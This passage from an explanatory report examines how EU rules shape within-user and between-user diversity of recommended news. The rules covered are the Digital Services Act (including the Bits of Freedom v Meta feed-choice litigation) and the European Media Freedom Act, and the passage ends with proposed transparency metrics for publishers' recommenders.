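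Choosing a feed has little effect if the app doesn't keep the choice. Facebook and Instagram already offered a feed without profiling, but users had trouble finding it, and the apps returned to the personalised feed whenever people reopened them. The Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom sued Meta and won in October 2025, shortly before a national election. The District Court of Amsterdam held that making people choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue" and violates the Act, and it ordered Meta to make users' choices persist. According to Fabbri, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld that order in March in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million.

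Dutch users have had a lasting switch since January 2026, although about 4% of them could not see it until at least mid-March. Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* credits the change with increasing "democratic resilience". The switch gives people more say, but whether they see more of the same news as others or more varied news depends on whom they follow.

Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. Fabbri reported at the end of July 2026 that the case was pending and that the Commission had issued no official interpretation of the rule. A ruling for Bits of Freedom could influence the rest of the EU, while a ruling for Meta might let it restore the old design in the Netherlands.

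Very large platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including those to the democratic process, and Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that this must include considering the design of their recommenders. This duty is the part of the Act most likely to affect diversity, because a platform could respond by widening the range of items in each feed or by adding the same election information to every feed. But the duty sets no target for either.

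Many of the services in this debate fall outside these rules. The General Court distinguished platforms from retailers that publish only their own information. By the same reasoning, a newspaper that recommends only its own articles isn't an online platform, nor is a broadcaster's app that carries only the broadcaster's programmes.

### The European Media Freedom Act

The European Media Freedom Act covers newspapers and broadcasters. Article 3 requires governments to respect people's right to a plurality of editorially independent media. The Act's preamble describes pluralism as being able to access a variety of services and content with diverse opinions. This standard concerns supply, so a country with 40 independent newspapers could meet it whether each citizen reads one of them, ten of them, or the same one as everybody else.

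Article 20 of the European Media Freedom Act gives people a right to change the settings of devices and interfaces that control access to programmes, such as connected televisions. According to informitv, it will apply from May 2027, while the Act's key provisions have applied since August 2025. A viewer will be able to move a favourite broadcaster's app to the front of the home screen. However, the preamble excludes individual programmes within an on-demand catalogue, so viewers won't have a right to reorder a broadcaster's own recommendations. If many people customise their screens, the services they see first will probably vary more from person to person.

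Article 20 allows national rules that give general-interest services a prominent place. Such rules come closest to synchronising users' perspectives because they can put the same public broadcaster in front of everyone, but they don't ensure that two viewers open the same programme or hear about the same event.

Hungary asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the Act, and the case was still pending in January 2026 (Liberties, 2026).

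| Rule | Within-user diversity | Between-user diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing ranking criteria | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Offering a feed without profiling | Depends on the alternative | Depends on the alternative |
| Reducing systemic risks | Possible effect, no target | Possible effect, no target |
| Protecting plural media | Makes wider reading possible | No direct effect |
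| Customising devices | Depends on the user | May rise |
| Prominence for general-interest services | No direct effect | May fall |

Public broadcasters must also provide a plurality of information and opinions impartially, according to a Commission explainer reprinted in Kurzy.cz's *European Media Freedom Act (Questions & Answers)*. An editor who takes this duty seriously should check individual feeds as well as the broadcaster's whole output.

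Public broadcasters that are all committed to universality can still need different targets for which users see the same content, because national law defines the rest of their remit, including whom they should bring together. Swiss law asks the national broadcaster to promote understanding and cohesion among the country's language communities, which is a good reason to recommend coverage of some of the same events to German- and French-speaking users. Belgium has separate public broadcasters for its language communities, so a common core of content within each broadcaster's audience is a more natural target there.

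Lawmakers can require honesty, protect users' choices and set a public broadcaster's mission. They should not choose which stories everyone sees each day, because a government with that power could leave out coverage of its own failures.

### What a platform should publish

Under current reporting rules, the public learns almost nothing about the balance between common and varied feeds. The Digital Services Act, in the version published by the Council of the EU, requires yearly public reports on content moderation, with figures such as those on complaints and automated errors, but these figures do not measure how similar users' feeds are.

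Regulators can find out more. The law firm Freshfields explains that they can ask very large platforms how their recommenders are designed and tested. Approved researchers can also get data for studying systemic risks. But ordinary users can't do either, and these powers don't reach a newspaper's recommender. A publisher with good logs could voluntarily release the following:

- the purpose of the recommender, who approved it, and which model of democracy it follows, if any;
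- the minimum number of common events and the minimum variety for each user, with the period each covers and the reasons for choosing it;
- who picks the common stories, by what criteria, and how users can recognise them;
- the share of users who received each minimum, what they opened, and the results for the tenth of users with the least variety and the tenth with the fewest common events;
- the overlap between pairs of users, compared with what random selection and a plain popularity list would have produced;
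- the share of users who changed each setting, how long their choices lasted, and what happened to both kinds of diversity afterwards;
- the results of experiments on the ranking, including those that failed, and every change to the targets or the measuring software.

A platform should publish these figures for groups large enough to hide any individual's reading, and let an independent auditor check them against the logs. The auditor should also check a sample of the software's story labels by hand.

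Suppose a newspaper aims to show every reader the same three events each day and at least four topics each week. It reports that 96% of readers saw the three events and that the average reader saw six topics, but that the tenth with the least variety saw only two. A critic could argue that the newspaper is succeeding with the shared events but failing to give some readers the minimum variety. Another might object that all three events usually come from national politics, and propose reserving one place for local news. The editors could reject that proposal, but they would have to defend their choice because readers can now see it.
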